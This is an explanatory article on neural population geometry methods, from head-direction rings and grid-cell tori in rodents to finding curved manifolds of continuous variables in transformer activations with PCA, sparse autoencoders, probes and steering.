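# Neural population geometry methods for finding continuous variables in transformers

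## Neural populations, transformer activations and the variables they carry

Neural population geometry is the study of the shapes formed by the joint activity of many neurons as the thing they represent changes. Its best-known results come from the navigation system of rodents. By recording many cells at once and examining the shape of the data, neuroscientists have recovered an animal's position and the direction it was facing without using video of the animal. The same approach applies to transformers, the networks behind current language models, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers also reported rings and other curves in transformer activations. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, argued for using one set of geometric tools on both brains and artificial networks, because both pose the same difficulty of having information in the joint activity of many units.

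### Head-direction cells and the ring

A head-direction cell is a neuron that fires fast only when the animal's head points a particular way. Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, recorded 239 cells from 16 rats as they foraged for food pellets in a cylinder, and classed 61 of the cells as head-direction cells. While recording 24 of these, the experimenters used a camera to track two lights on the rat's head 60 times a second. They counted the spikes (electrical pulses) that each cell fired at each head direction and divided by the time the rat had spent facing that way. The result is the cell's tuning curve, which is its average activity as a function of the variable it responds to. The curves were roughly triangular, with firing that peaked at the cell's preferred direction, at 35 spikes per second on average, fell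 linearly on either side, and nearly stopped outside a range of about 90°. Different cells preferred different directions, spread evenly around the full circle.

Now suppose four cells are considered together. To keep the arithmetic easy, let their preferred directions be 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and let each cell fire at 20 + 20 cos(θ − p) spikes per second, where θ is the head direction and p is the cell's preferred direction. As the head turns, their firing rates change as follows.

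| Head direction | Cell A (0°) | Cell B (90°) | Cell C (180°) | Cell D (270°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 45° | 34 | 34 | 6 | 6 |
| 90° | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 270° | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 360° | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Each row is a population state, which is the activity of all recorded units at one moment, treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Every state here lies at a distance of 28.3 from the middle point (20, 20, 20, 20), and after a full turn the state returns to where it began. Cell C always fires at 40 minus the rate of cell A, and D at 40 minus the rate of B, so the path lies in a plane inside the four-dimensional space. Because every state is also the same distance from the middle point, the path is a circle. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives the two-cell version, in which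 two such tuning curves 90° apart trace a circle and a wider offset produces an ellipse.

A smooth set of this kind, on or near which the points lie, is called a manifold. The manifold of one circular variable is a ring. Its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the angle, specifies a point's position on the ring, but its linear dimension is 2 because the smallest linear space that contains the ring is a plane.

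Real head-direction cells have narrower tuning curves than these, which changes the shape of the manifold. If the four cells had triangular curves 90° wide, all of them would be silent at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. As the heading turned, the state would move out along one axis, back to zero and out along the next, tracing four spokes instead of a loop. Eight such cells spaced 45° apart restore the loop because neighbouring curves overlap, but the loop bends through far more of the space. Its best two straight axes hold only about 42% of the variance, and it takes six to pass 90%. Kriegeskorte and Wei show more generally that narrower tuning curves make the manifold more curved and increase the number of axes it needs. The intrinsic dimension is 1 in all of these cases.

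Experimenters apply this argument in reverse. They record the cells and plot the point cloud, and if it forms a ring, they infer that the cells jointly carry one circular variable. They may do this before they know what the variable is. For head direction, a few dozen cells have been enough. The points never sit exactly on the ring because neurons fire irregularly, so the same heading gives a slightly different state each time. Chung and Abbott concede that such a cloud is often not a manifold in the mathematical sense, and neuroscientists use the word loosely.

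Some critics doubt that studying neural populations has taught neuroscience more than studying single cells had. The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* addresses this criticism. Its most persuasive argument is that the same geometric structure appears across individual animals, even though no two brains share the same neurons.

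### Grid cells and the torus

Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, respond to position. Each one fires at many places on the floor, which form a regular lattice of triangles, like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb. Grid cells come in modules, and the cells within a module share the spacing and orientation of their lattices and differ only in how far each lattice is shifted (Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues, 2025, *Hexagons all the way down*).

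If the spacing is 50 cm, a rat that walks 50 cm along one line of the lattice reaches a spot where every cell in the module fires exactly as it did at the start, so the population state is the same. The same happens along a second lattice line, at 60° to the first. The state therefore depends only on where the rat is within one tile, a rhombus with sides of 50 cm, and a rat that leaves the tile by one edge enters an identical tile by the opposite edge. Gluing each edge of the rhombus to the opposite one represents this without jumps. Joining one pair of edges makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The torus is the shape of the module's code, not of the floor, which is flat. The code has two independent circular variables, and the activity of a single module is not enough to determine which tile the rat is in.

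The number of cells also matters. Schøyen and colleagues show that three grid cells can be enough to give every place in a tile a different state, but that the torus appears only with about 20 cells if their shifts are random, or six with the best possible arrangement. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) reports the torus in recordings of 66 to 189 grid cells per module in rats. Theorists had predicted it from models of continuous attractors, which are continuous sets of stable states to which a network returns after a disturbance. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) reviews those models.

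### What a transformer holds at each token

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps one long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to; the standard account of it is Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In slightly simplified form, the vector after layer l is

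x(l) = x(l−1) + the sum of what the layer's components compute from x(l−1).

Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that researchers often study, has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token after each layer. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 32,000 vectors, each of which can be treated as the counterpart of a population state in a brain.

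A **linear probe** is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some variable from these vectors. It multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results, which amounts to measuring how far the vector extends along one direction. If the probe predicts well, the vectors contain information about the variable, though the model may not use it.

**Superposition** is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, using overlapping directions. For example, a plane can hold three features along directions 120° apart, but they interfere with one another. When only one is active, at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5. In thousands of dimensions, a huge number of directions fit with far smaller overlaps, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

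A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Researchers use SAEs to undo superposition without having to specify in advance what to look for. People or language models then label each direction based on the texts that activate it.

**Steering** means changing an activation during a forward pass (one run of the network on an input) to see how the model's behaviour changes. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes the usual method for truthfulness, which is to average the activations for several true statements, subtract the average for similar false ones, and push activations in the direction of the difference.

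### Single directions or curved manifolds

The idea of superposition and the three tools (linear probes, SAEs and steering) developed alongside the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature is a direction in activation space and that the feature's strength is the distance along it. However, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction along which a model writes a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction along which a probe reads it. For example, in two dimensions, if the model writes a feature as (1, 0), a probe with weights (1, 100) correctly reads it as 1, although the angle between the two vectors is more than 89°. This requires a very long probe vector, which would also magnify any stray activity on the second axis a hundredfold. The paper also shows that when the lengths of both kinds of vector stay close to 1, the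 two directions must be closely aligned.

In the four-cell ring, a single direction is not enough to identify the heading. The reading along cell A's axis is 20 at both 90° and 270°, so these opposite headings look the same. A second probe along cell B's axis distinguishes them. A curved manifold can therefore be fully readable with linear probes even though it is not a single direction. The problem is worse for steering, because moving the state in a straight line from 0° to 180° takes it through (20, 20, 20, 20), a pattern that no heading produces.

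Goodfire saw this in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The vectors for different car positions formed a curve. Moving the state along the curve made the car move smoothly up and down the hill, but moving it in a straight line between two positions made the predicted picture incoherent. Some of these lines also crossed another part of the curve, which made the car jump to a position out of sequence.

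Papers from 2025 and 2026 find such curves in language models too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that represents a count along a one-dimensional curve. The curve bends through a few dimensions, which keeps neighbouring values distinguishable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving an activation smoothly along a curve produces smooth changes in what a model writes about a temperature or a colour. This is better evidence than a plot of the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) takes a position between linear and curved accounts, fitting a family of linear probes to activations that vary with the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. Curvature limits how well any one direction fits the full range, but a family of probes that each cover part of the range fits very well.

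Curves seem to be a normal way for a model to represent a quantity or a cycle, though many other features seem to be straight. Goodfire calls the evidence for curves "abundant and undeniable", and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls manifolds ubiquitous. But that paper starts from concepts that already vary along a range and samples text that varies mainly in that respect, so it was likely to find curves. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) looks for manifolds in the weights of an autoencoder, without choosing the concepts beforehand. It found curved surfaces, but most of the concepts it examined looked like one or a few straight directions.

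An SAE has trouble with curved representations because it describes activations only with a list of directions. Goodfire gives the example of a curve along which a language model arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The SAE covers this curve with 23 features. Their automatic labels include words that begin with "Port" and legal terms such as "Petitioner", but none mentions rhyme.

### Recording from a brain and from a transformer

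Researchers who apply neuroscientists' methods to such curves have large advantages over neuroscientists. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher on artificial networks, lists them. A neuroscientist records a sample of the cells, chosen partly by where the electrode lands, and only while the probe works and the animal lives. A researcher with a transformer can record every unit without measurement noise, on as many inputs as the computer can process, and can return to the identical network a year later. The researcher can also inspect the connections and their strengths, and can set any activation to any value, while a neuroscientist has only comparatively blunt ways of switching cells on or off.

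Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that this makes artificial networks the right place to test whether the standard analyses of neural data work, which neuroscientists have seldom checked.

In neural population data, each axis is a cell with a tuning curve worth plotting. The axes of the residual stream are, in theory, arbitrary, because an engineer could rotate every vector and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model does. A single coordinate would then mean no more than any random direction. In practice, the axes are not quite arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) discusses evidence that the coordinates stand out somewhat, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.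 Still, there is little reason to expect a residual-stream coordinate to behave like a head-direction cell. Geometry avoids this problem because, as Kriegeskorte and Wei stress, rotating the axes does not change the distances between points, so a ring remains a ring whichever way the axes run.

Rotation doesn't reduce the number of variables in a residual-stream vector, which may hold the current word, its place in the sentence, the language, the topic and much else. Adding one independent variable to the four-cell ring, along a fifth axis, turns the ring into a cylinder, and with thirty added, no plot will show the ring. The absence of measurement noise helps less than it seems to, because the other variables scatter the points just as noise would. Neuroscientists face a milder form of this problem and can solve much of it by choosing which cells to analyze. In the recordings of Gardner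 and colleagues, grid cells made up between 7.8% and 25.6% of the total, and a clustering procedure sorted them into six modules before the search for a torus. A transformer's residual stream has no such group of coordinates to pick out, so the analyst has to isolate the variable by other means, beginning with the choice of texts, token positions and layers.

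## Choosing which activations to analyse

The same recording can show a clean torus or a shapeless blob, depending on which cells the analyst includes in the point cloud (the set of population states under study). In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) used two standard programs to make three-dimensional plots of the joint activity of 483 grid cells that Gardner and colleagues had recorded in one rat. Neither plot had a recognisable shape, but when they kept only 75 of the cells, they found three clear loops in the data.

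### Sorting the cells

Gardner and colleagues sorted their cells into grid modules by comparing maps of where each cell fired. They divided the floor into 10 cm squares, computed each cell's firing rate in each square, and measured how well the resulting map matched copies of itself shifted by various distances and directions. A grid cell's map matches its copy whenever the shift equals a step of the lattice, so cells from one module give nearly the same pattern of matches even though their lattices are offset from one another. They then used a clustering program to group cells with similar patterns. The largest cluster in each recording held mostly cells with no clear periodicity, and the remaining clusters were the grid modules.

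They also excluded cells that responded to head direction as well as place, scoring each cell from 0 (equal firing in all directions) to 1 (firing in one direction only) and dropping those above 0.3. A module of cells that respond to both carries three circular variables, so its activity should spread over a 3-torus, which takes more cells to detect.

Even after this sorting, the 111 remaining grid cells of one module showed no torus during slow-wave sleep. When Gardner and colleagues divided the module's cells again, this time by firing rhythm, the torus reappeared in 69 cells that fired in bursts.

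This way of finding modules depends on knowing where the rat was, but Hermansen and colleagues used only the cells' activity. They measured how strongly each pair of cells fired together at time lags of up to a few seconds, then grouped cells that had similar correlations with all the others. In the group of 75 cells, one loop followed the rat's head direction and the other two followed the axes of the grid, so these cells were largely the kind that Gardner and colleagues had dropped. One rat's recording contains both a torus and a 3-torus, and which one an analysis finds depends on which cells are selected.

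The method also works when an animal runs in place. In one mouse on a wheel, it found three groups of 25, 49 and 65 cells, each with signs of a torus. Only 82 of these 139 cells had passed an earlier test for likely grid cells, which was based on their firing along the track.

### How much unrelated activity a torus survives

Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, used simulations to measure how much the selection matters. They took the real path of a rat over 1,000 seconds and simulated how several kinds of cells would fire along it. They then applied persistent cohomology, a method that counts the holes in a point cloud and records the range of distance scales over which each one lasts. A torus has two independent loops, so they counted a run as a success if exactly two loops stood out.

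About 20 idealised grid cells were enough. With spikes as irregular as those of real cortical cells, it took about 80, and Kang and colleagues warn that real recordings might need far more. Some recordings need fewer, judging by the mouse with a group of 25 cells.

They then added cells unrelated to the grid. The torus remained detectable until there were about twice as many of these as grid cells. It can be harder to detect in real data. In the sleeping rat, the torus was hidden even though all 111 cells belonged to the right module.

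The analysis can also fail in other ways on mixtures of two structured populations. Grid cells and head-direction cells together should trace a 3-torus, and they did in fairly balanced mixtures, but when one population greatly outnumbered the other, the analysis found only the larger population's shape. Cells from two grid modules should trace a four-dimensional torus, but the enclosure held too few tiles of either lattice for the rat to visit every combination of positions. When Kang and colleagues shrank both lattices to a quarter of their size, the expected four loops appeared. Text has the same problem. If hot days nearly always appear in sentences about summer, adding more such sentences won't fill the surface that temperature and season jointly span.

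In simulations, the success rate of persistent cohomology hardly changed when random weighted sums of several grid cells replaced the single cells. Each sum is roughly what an electrode records when it picks up several neurons at once, and the sums no longer looked like grid cells. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma helps explain the result, because it shows that a random projection into enough dimensions nearly preserves the distances between points, and persistent cohomology uses only distances. The residual stream's axes are largely arbitrary, so a variable there is probably spread over many coordinates in a similar way, and the simulations suggest that this need not hide its shape.

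Superposition is a harder problem because a residual-stream vector mixes many structures in overlapping directions that no rotation can separate. Kang and colleagues summed only grid cells from one module, so the torus was the only structure present.

The variable of interest may also account for a tiny part of the variance in the activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six successive stages and found that the average activations for the stages lay in order along a slightly bent line. The plane that best fits this line accounted for 1.13% of the variance of the model's token activations. As a loose comparison, Kang and colleagues could no longer detect their torus when about two-thirds of the cells were unrelated to it.

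### Layer, token position and text

Most studies of transformers take one vector per text, from one layer and one token position, usually the last token. Language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole text.

Papers differ in which layer they analyse. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses a late layer, so that the model will have finished computing the variable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses layer 19 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses layer 1, where a linear probe did well.

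How much the layer matters depends on the variable and the model. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied ordered quantities in three open models. The average activations for each bracket depth (how many brackets enclose a token) lay mostly along one axis from the first layers on, probably because the bracket tokens themselves contain much of the information about depth. For Python indentation, the share of the variance along a single axis ranged from 46% to 98% across the layers of Qwen3-4B, but only from 43% to 52% in Gemma-2-9B. A researcher who looked at only one layer of one model could therefore conclude either that indentation varies almost entirely along one axis or that about half of the variance lies outside it.

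It also matters whether the model generated the text itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared a model's own text with text from elsewhere. The average activations for each quantity formed an ordered curve on both kinds of text, but the curves on the model's own text pointed in different directions from those on the other text, mostly with little change of shape. Pooling the two kinds of text therefore usually mixes two rotated copies of roughly the same curve.

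The main choice is between templates and natural text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* mostly uses templates, such as "They are {age} years old" with 99 different ages. A template changes one variable and holds nearly everything else constant, which is roughly equivalent to picking out a module in a brain. But the resulting curve may be specific to that sentence. Natural text avoids this problem, but all the other variables change too. For instance, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) used web excerpts that end in a weekday and found that the preceding words shift all seven weekdays together.

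### Centroids and individual tokens

The usual remedy is to average. A centroid is the average activation over all inputs that share one value of a variable. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives a model of activations that explains why averaging helps:

x = φ(z) + η(ξ)

Here z is the value of the variable, φ(z) is the matching point on its manifold, and η(ξ) is the contribution of ξ, everything else in the text. If ξ varies independently of z, the average of η(ξ) over many texts with the same z is nearly the same vector for every z. The centroids then trace the manifold, shifted by that vector.

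An invented example shows how much averaging can help. Suppose the manifold is a ring of radius 1, and the other variables add random scatter of 0.3 along each of 1,000 axes. The activations of two tokens with the same value will typically lie 13.4 apart, and those of two tokens from opposite sides of the ring 13.6 apart. The ring barely affects the distances, so a method that uses distances in the full space will miss it. Averaging the activations of 400 tokens for each value shrinks the scatter by a factor of 20. Two separate averages for the same value would then lie about 0.7 apart and averages for opposite values about 2.1 apart, which makes the ring easy to find.

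Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight axes along which points vary most, could pick out this ring without averaging, because the scatter is evenly spread. In real activations, however, other variables often vary more than the one of interest and take up the leading axes. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* gives this kind of mixing as its reason for averaging before PCA.

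A clean curve of centroids is weaker evidence than a clean curve of tokens. Bassi and Tomar call it "necessary but not sufficient" for individual tokens to lie near a curve. The tokens for each value might form two separate clusters, such as one for English text and one for German, with the centroid in the empty space between them. Centroids also reflect anything else that changes along with the variable. When there are few values, the number of centroids partly determines the shape, since any three centroids lie in a plane.

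To compute centroids, a researcher has to know the variable already. The analyses that found tori in brains don't have this weakness. Gardner and colleagues computed each point from neural activity at a single moment, smoothed over a fraction of a second, without using the rat's position.

### Isolating a variable's subspace

When labels are available, the simplest way to isolate a variable is to apply PCA to its centroids and keep the few axes that hold most of their variance. Bassi and Tomar tested these axes by replacing a token's position along the top three with that of a token with a different value, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. This reduced the accuracy of linear probes more than 28 times as much as swapping along three random directions. Accuracy fell sharply even for the size of numbers, whose centroids formed no orderly curve. Information about a variable can therefore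 be concentrated in a small subspace without having an orderly shape there.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it tends to break up a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed set of features is active at every point of the manifold and serves as its coordinate axes. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, and features for different stretches are rarely active together. In dilution, the features overlap, but no small group of them accounts for the whole manifold.

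The researchers first trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, tori and Möbius strips. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they used about four features at a time. They shattered the shapes when they used fewer and diluted them when they used more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found dilution, with SAEs needing many more features to rebuild a manifold than the manifold has linear dimensions. Along the manifold of years, some features carried information about the decade, while others activated for years ending in a particular digit. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a similar split for temperature, with a feature for cold weather at one end of the curve and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

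To put a manifold back together, an analyst has to work out which features belong to it. Comparing the features' directions works poorly, because features that cover distant stretches of one curve can point in unrelated directions. The researchers had more success with the patterns in which features switch on and off. They set sᵢ to 1 when feature i is active and to −1 when it is not, and fitted the probability of each pattern as

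p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. This is the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ for how much features i and j go together, or exclude each other, once the model has allowed for all the rest. The features of a captured manifold have positive values of J between them. The features of a shattered one have strongly negative values, because they take turns. Either way, the strong links mark them out as a group.

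In Llama 3.1 8B, this procedure recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks how imprecise measurements in scientific text are. They compared ways to group features using only three features from each of three manifolds, and they describe the whole approach as a workaround.

A newer design builds the groups in from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a paper on vision models, uses a dictionary of small blocks of directions. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but the activation can take any position within an active block. In an example from *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), a whole colour circle can switch on as one unit.

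Modell goes back to labels, with a method called the Manifold Probe. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict the variable itself. The Manifold Probe looks for whichever functions of the variable are easiest to predict. It searches for a function f and a set of weights w and b that minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + a penalty on large weights + a penalty on wiggly functions

over all the examples i. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect and useless answer. The probe then finds the next most predictable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, for each function fₖ, a regression of the activations on fₖ gives the direction uₖ in which the model writes it. The estimated manifold is

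φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

On the four-cell ring of head directions, the probe would find √2 cos θ and √2 sin θ, or a rotated version of them. The directions would be 14.1 × (1, 0, −1, 0) and 14.1 × (0, 1, 0, −1), which together reconstruct the ring exactly. An ordinary linear probe trained to predict the heading in degrees could explain only 61% of the heading's variance, because the heading drops from 360 to 0 at one point on the ring, while any linear function of the activations changes continuously around it.

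Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The most predictable function was almost exactly the year. After a rotation that made the functions easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades, though the linear readings explained only 34% to 44% of each function's variance on new titles. Adding the manifold's vector for a chosen year made the model more likely to give that year as the release date. This effect peaked at layers 8 and 14 and was gone by layer 20, although the year was about as readable in the later layers as in the middle ones. The layer where a manifold is easiest to see may therefore be too late for changing how the model uses it.

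The method's main weakness is its assumption that the variable is independent of everything else in the text. Artists and styles change over the years, so part of the "year" manifold may represent them instead. The probe also needs a lot of labelled examples, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model, unless the researcher first reduces the dimension of the activations.

### Whether variables have separate subspaces

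Choosing activations would be easier if each variable had its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, because projecting onto one subspace would then remove the other variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether training produces this arrangement. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel and gave every combination of outputs its own token, so the tokens did not explicitly show that there were five processes. Tracking one process takes two numbers. A model can track the five separately in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions or track every combination jointly in 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

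After training on these sequences, a small transformer had 95% of the variance in its activations in 11 dimensions. Larger models with more than enough dimensions to represent the processes jointly gave similar results. To find each process's subspace, the researchers varied that process alone, held the other four fixed, subtracted the average and applied PCA. The dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they overlapped only a little. In another experiment, the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking. The models still used about ten dimensions early in training and more only later.

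These models were small and their data was artificial. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) studied ten pretrained language models and found them less tidy. Zhang and Marin-Llobet wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. For each sentence, they recorded how many sentences had passed since the last language switch and since the last topic change. The switching schedule gave them a balanced set of combinations of the two counts. For each count, the activation centroids for the values 0, 1 and 2 define a plane.

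Removing the language plane from the activations and retraining the probe reduced the probe's above-chance accuracy on the language count by 84%. Removing the topic plane instead reduced it by only 1.6%. For the topic count, which was harder to read even before any removal, removing the topic plane reduced above-chance accuracy by 57%, and removing the language plane reduced it by 2.8%. The planes still overlapped somewhat: the smallest angle between them averaged 54°, against 80° for unrelated planes, and a probe confined to one plane could partly read the other count. Two variables can evidently share some directions and still be separable, which is enough for many analyses.

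Zhang and Marin-Llobet also moved activations from one centroid towards another. A full move changed a probe's output to the intended value in 94% of cases. They tested only one move's effect on the models' predictions, from 1 to 2 on the language count, and it had no consistent effect on whether the models predicted English or German next.

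## Reducing the number of dimensions

Each chosen activation is a list of dozens or thousands of numbers. Dimensionality reduction replaces it with a shorter list and always discards some information, so the right method depends on the question. Some methods keep the directions in which the activations vary most, some preserve which activations are close together, and others keep only what relates to a chosen variable.

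### Principal component analysis

After subtracting the average from every point, PCA finds the direction v, a vector of length 1, that maximises

(1/n) Σ (v · xᵢ)²

This is the variance of the n points xᵢ along v. PCA then finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of units varies together, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The first m components span the m-dimensional flat subspace closest to the points, measured by squared distance.

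PCA is suited to finding where most of the variance lies. It discards every direction of small variance, even one that holds the variable of interest, and a few extreme points can determine the leading axes. For example, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* reports that in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA, the vector at the first token position is so much longer than the others that it hides the structure among them. Many of the paper's plots therefore omit that position.

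### Why a ring gives pairs of sines and cosines

For a ring, we can work out the principal components exactly. Suppose N units have preferred directions p₁, p₂, … spaced evenly around the circle, and every unit has the same tuning curve, shifted to its own preferred direction. If all headings are equally common, the covariance c(q) of two units depends only on the gap q between their preferred directions. It is the same for a gap of 30° clockwise as for 30° anticlockwise, so c(q) = c(−q).

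Now take the pattern in which unit j has the value cos(kpⱼ), for a whole number k, and multiply it by the covariance matrix. The result for unit i is

Σⱼ c(pᵢ − pⱼ) cos(kpⱼ)

Writing pⱼ as pᵢ − q turns the cosine into cos(kpᵢ)cos(kq) + sin(kpᵢ)sin(kq). The terms with sin(kq) cancel, because every gap q has a partner −q with the same covariance. That leaves

λₖ cos(kpᵢ), where λₖ = Σ c(q) cos(kq)

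Multiplying the pattern by the matrix gives the same pattern times a number, so the pattern is an eigenvector. The same steps work for sin(kpⱼ) and give the same λₖ. The principal components therefore come in pairs of equal variance, one pair for each k. The population state's coordinates along the k-th pair are (aₖ cos kθ, aₖ sin kθ), where θ is the heading and aₖ² is proportional to λₖ. As the head makes a full turn, the state goes around a circle once in the first pair, twice in the second, and so on.

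The tuning curve determines how the variance divides among the pairs. For a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of s radians, the variance in the k-th pair is proportional to exp(−k²s²). A narrow curve contains many frequencies, so it spreads the variance over many pairs.

| Pairs kept | Dimensions | Variance held, s = 0.5 (29°) | Variance held, s = 0.2 (11°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 61% | 24% |
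| 2 | 4 | 90% | 46% |
| 3 | 6 | 98% | 64% |
| 4 | 8 | over 99% | 77% |
| 5 | 10 | over 99% | 87% |
| 6 | 12 | over 99% | 93% |

The rat head-direction cells described earlier fall between the two cases. The animal's heading is the only thing that varies, so the intrinsic dimension is 1 in both columns. The linear dimension, measured as the number of components needed to hold 90% of the variance, is 4 in one column and 12 in the other, where s = 0.2. A researcher who took the number of components as the number of encoded variables would be wrong by a factor of 12 at s = 0.2.

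### How far linear and intrinsic dimension can diverge

*Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) derives the same pattern of eigenvalues and extends it to several variables. For one variable, halving the width of the tuning curves doubles the linear dimension. When the same units jointly encode several variables, the linear dimension grows exponentially with the number of variables. With broad Gaussian tuning to eight variables, capturing 95% of the variance takes more than 600,000 axes. The growth is also exponential when a unit's response is a product of separate responses, as when attention scales up a neuron's response to an image.

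Dimensions add when variables have separate subspaces and multiply when units are tuned to combinations of variables. With s = 0.5, a ring needs four axes for 90% of the variance. Two circular variables with separate sets of units make two separate rings, which need eight axes. If every unit instead responds to a particular combination of the two values, the manifold is a torus and needs 30 axes for 90% of the variance. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 axes, too few for the kind of joint code De and Chaudhuri describe over eight variables. The small transformers of Shai and colleagues did not show this growth because their representations of the five processes were nearly separate.

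If neural manifolds are this nonlinear, PCA's success in neuroscience is puzzling. De and Chaudhuri suggest that laboratory tasks may be too simple to reveal the full dimension, or that brain regions differ, with motor cortex perhaps using flatter codes than the hippocampus. They also concede that the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension may be modest when neurons are broadly tuned to one or two variables, such as head direction. Their proofs assume certain tuning curves, which a given brain area may or may not have. Noise would only raise the linear dimension further.

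### The same pairs in language models

The derivation above assumes that the units are evenly spaced copies of one another, which isn't true of a transformer's units. But the same argument works for the centroids. If the similarity of two centroids depends only on how far apart their values are on a cycle, the principal components are again sines and cosines of the value.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this symmetry to text. They begin with word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector learned from how often words appear near each other. Earlier work had shown that these vectors follow the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

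Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together. An entry is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. For the months, the entry depends almost entirely on the number of months between them, so January relates to March much as June relates to August. Sines and cosines follow by the same steps as for the neurons.

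The variances of successive pairs fall more slowly than they do for Gaussian tuning. Karkada and colleagues find that the association between two months decays roughly exponentially with the time between them. For a cycle with many points, this makes the variance of the k-th pair proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²k²), where σ sets how fast the association decays. In embeddings built from English Wikipedia, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair of month components, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. The two eigenvalues in each pair would be equal if the symmetry were perfect, so the months are only approximately interchangeable.

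The predicted curves also closely match the internal representations of a large language model. For sequences with two ends, such as years, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples from the higher frequencies. The month circle remained in word embeddings even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that named two or more months, because the use of many other words, such as those for seasonal things, also varies with the time of year. This is good evidence about where the circle comes from, but it doesn't show that a model uses the circle to calculate with dates, since word embedding models also have the circle and don't do such calculations.

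### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

If counting principal components overstates the number of variables, one might hope to measure the intrinsic dimension directly. One common measure, the participation ratio, is no help, because it is also linear:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The participation ratio equals 1 if one axis holds all the variance and N if N axes share it equally. For the ring, it is 4.3 when s = 0.5 and 11.7 when s = 0.2.

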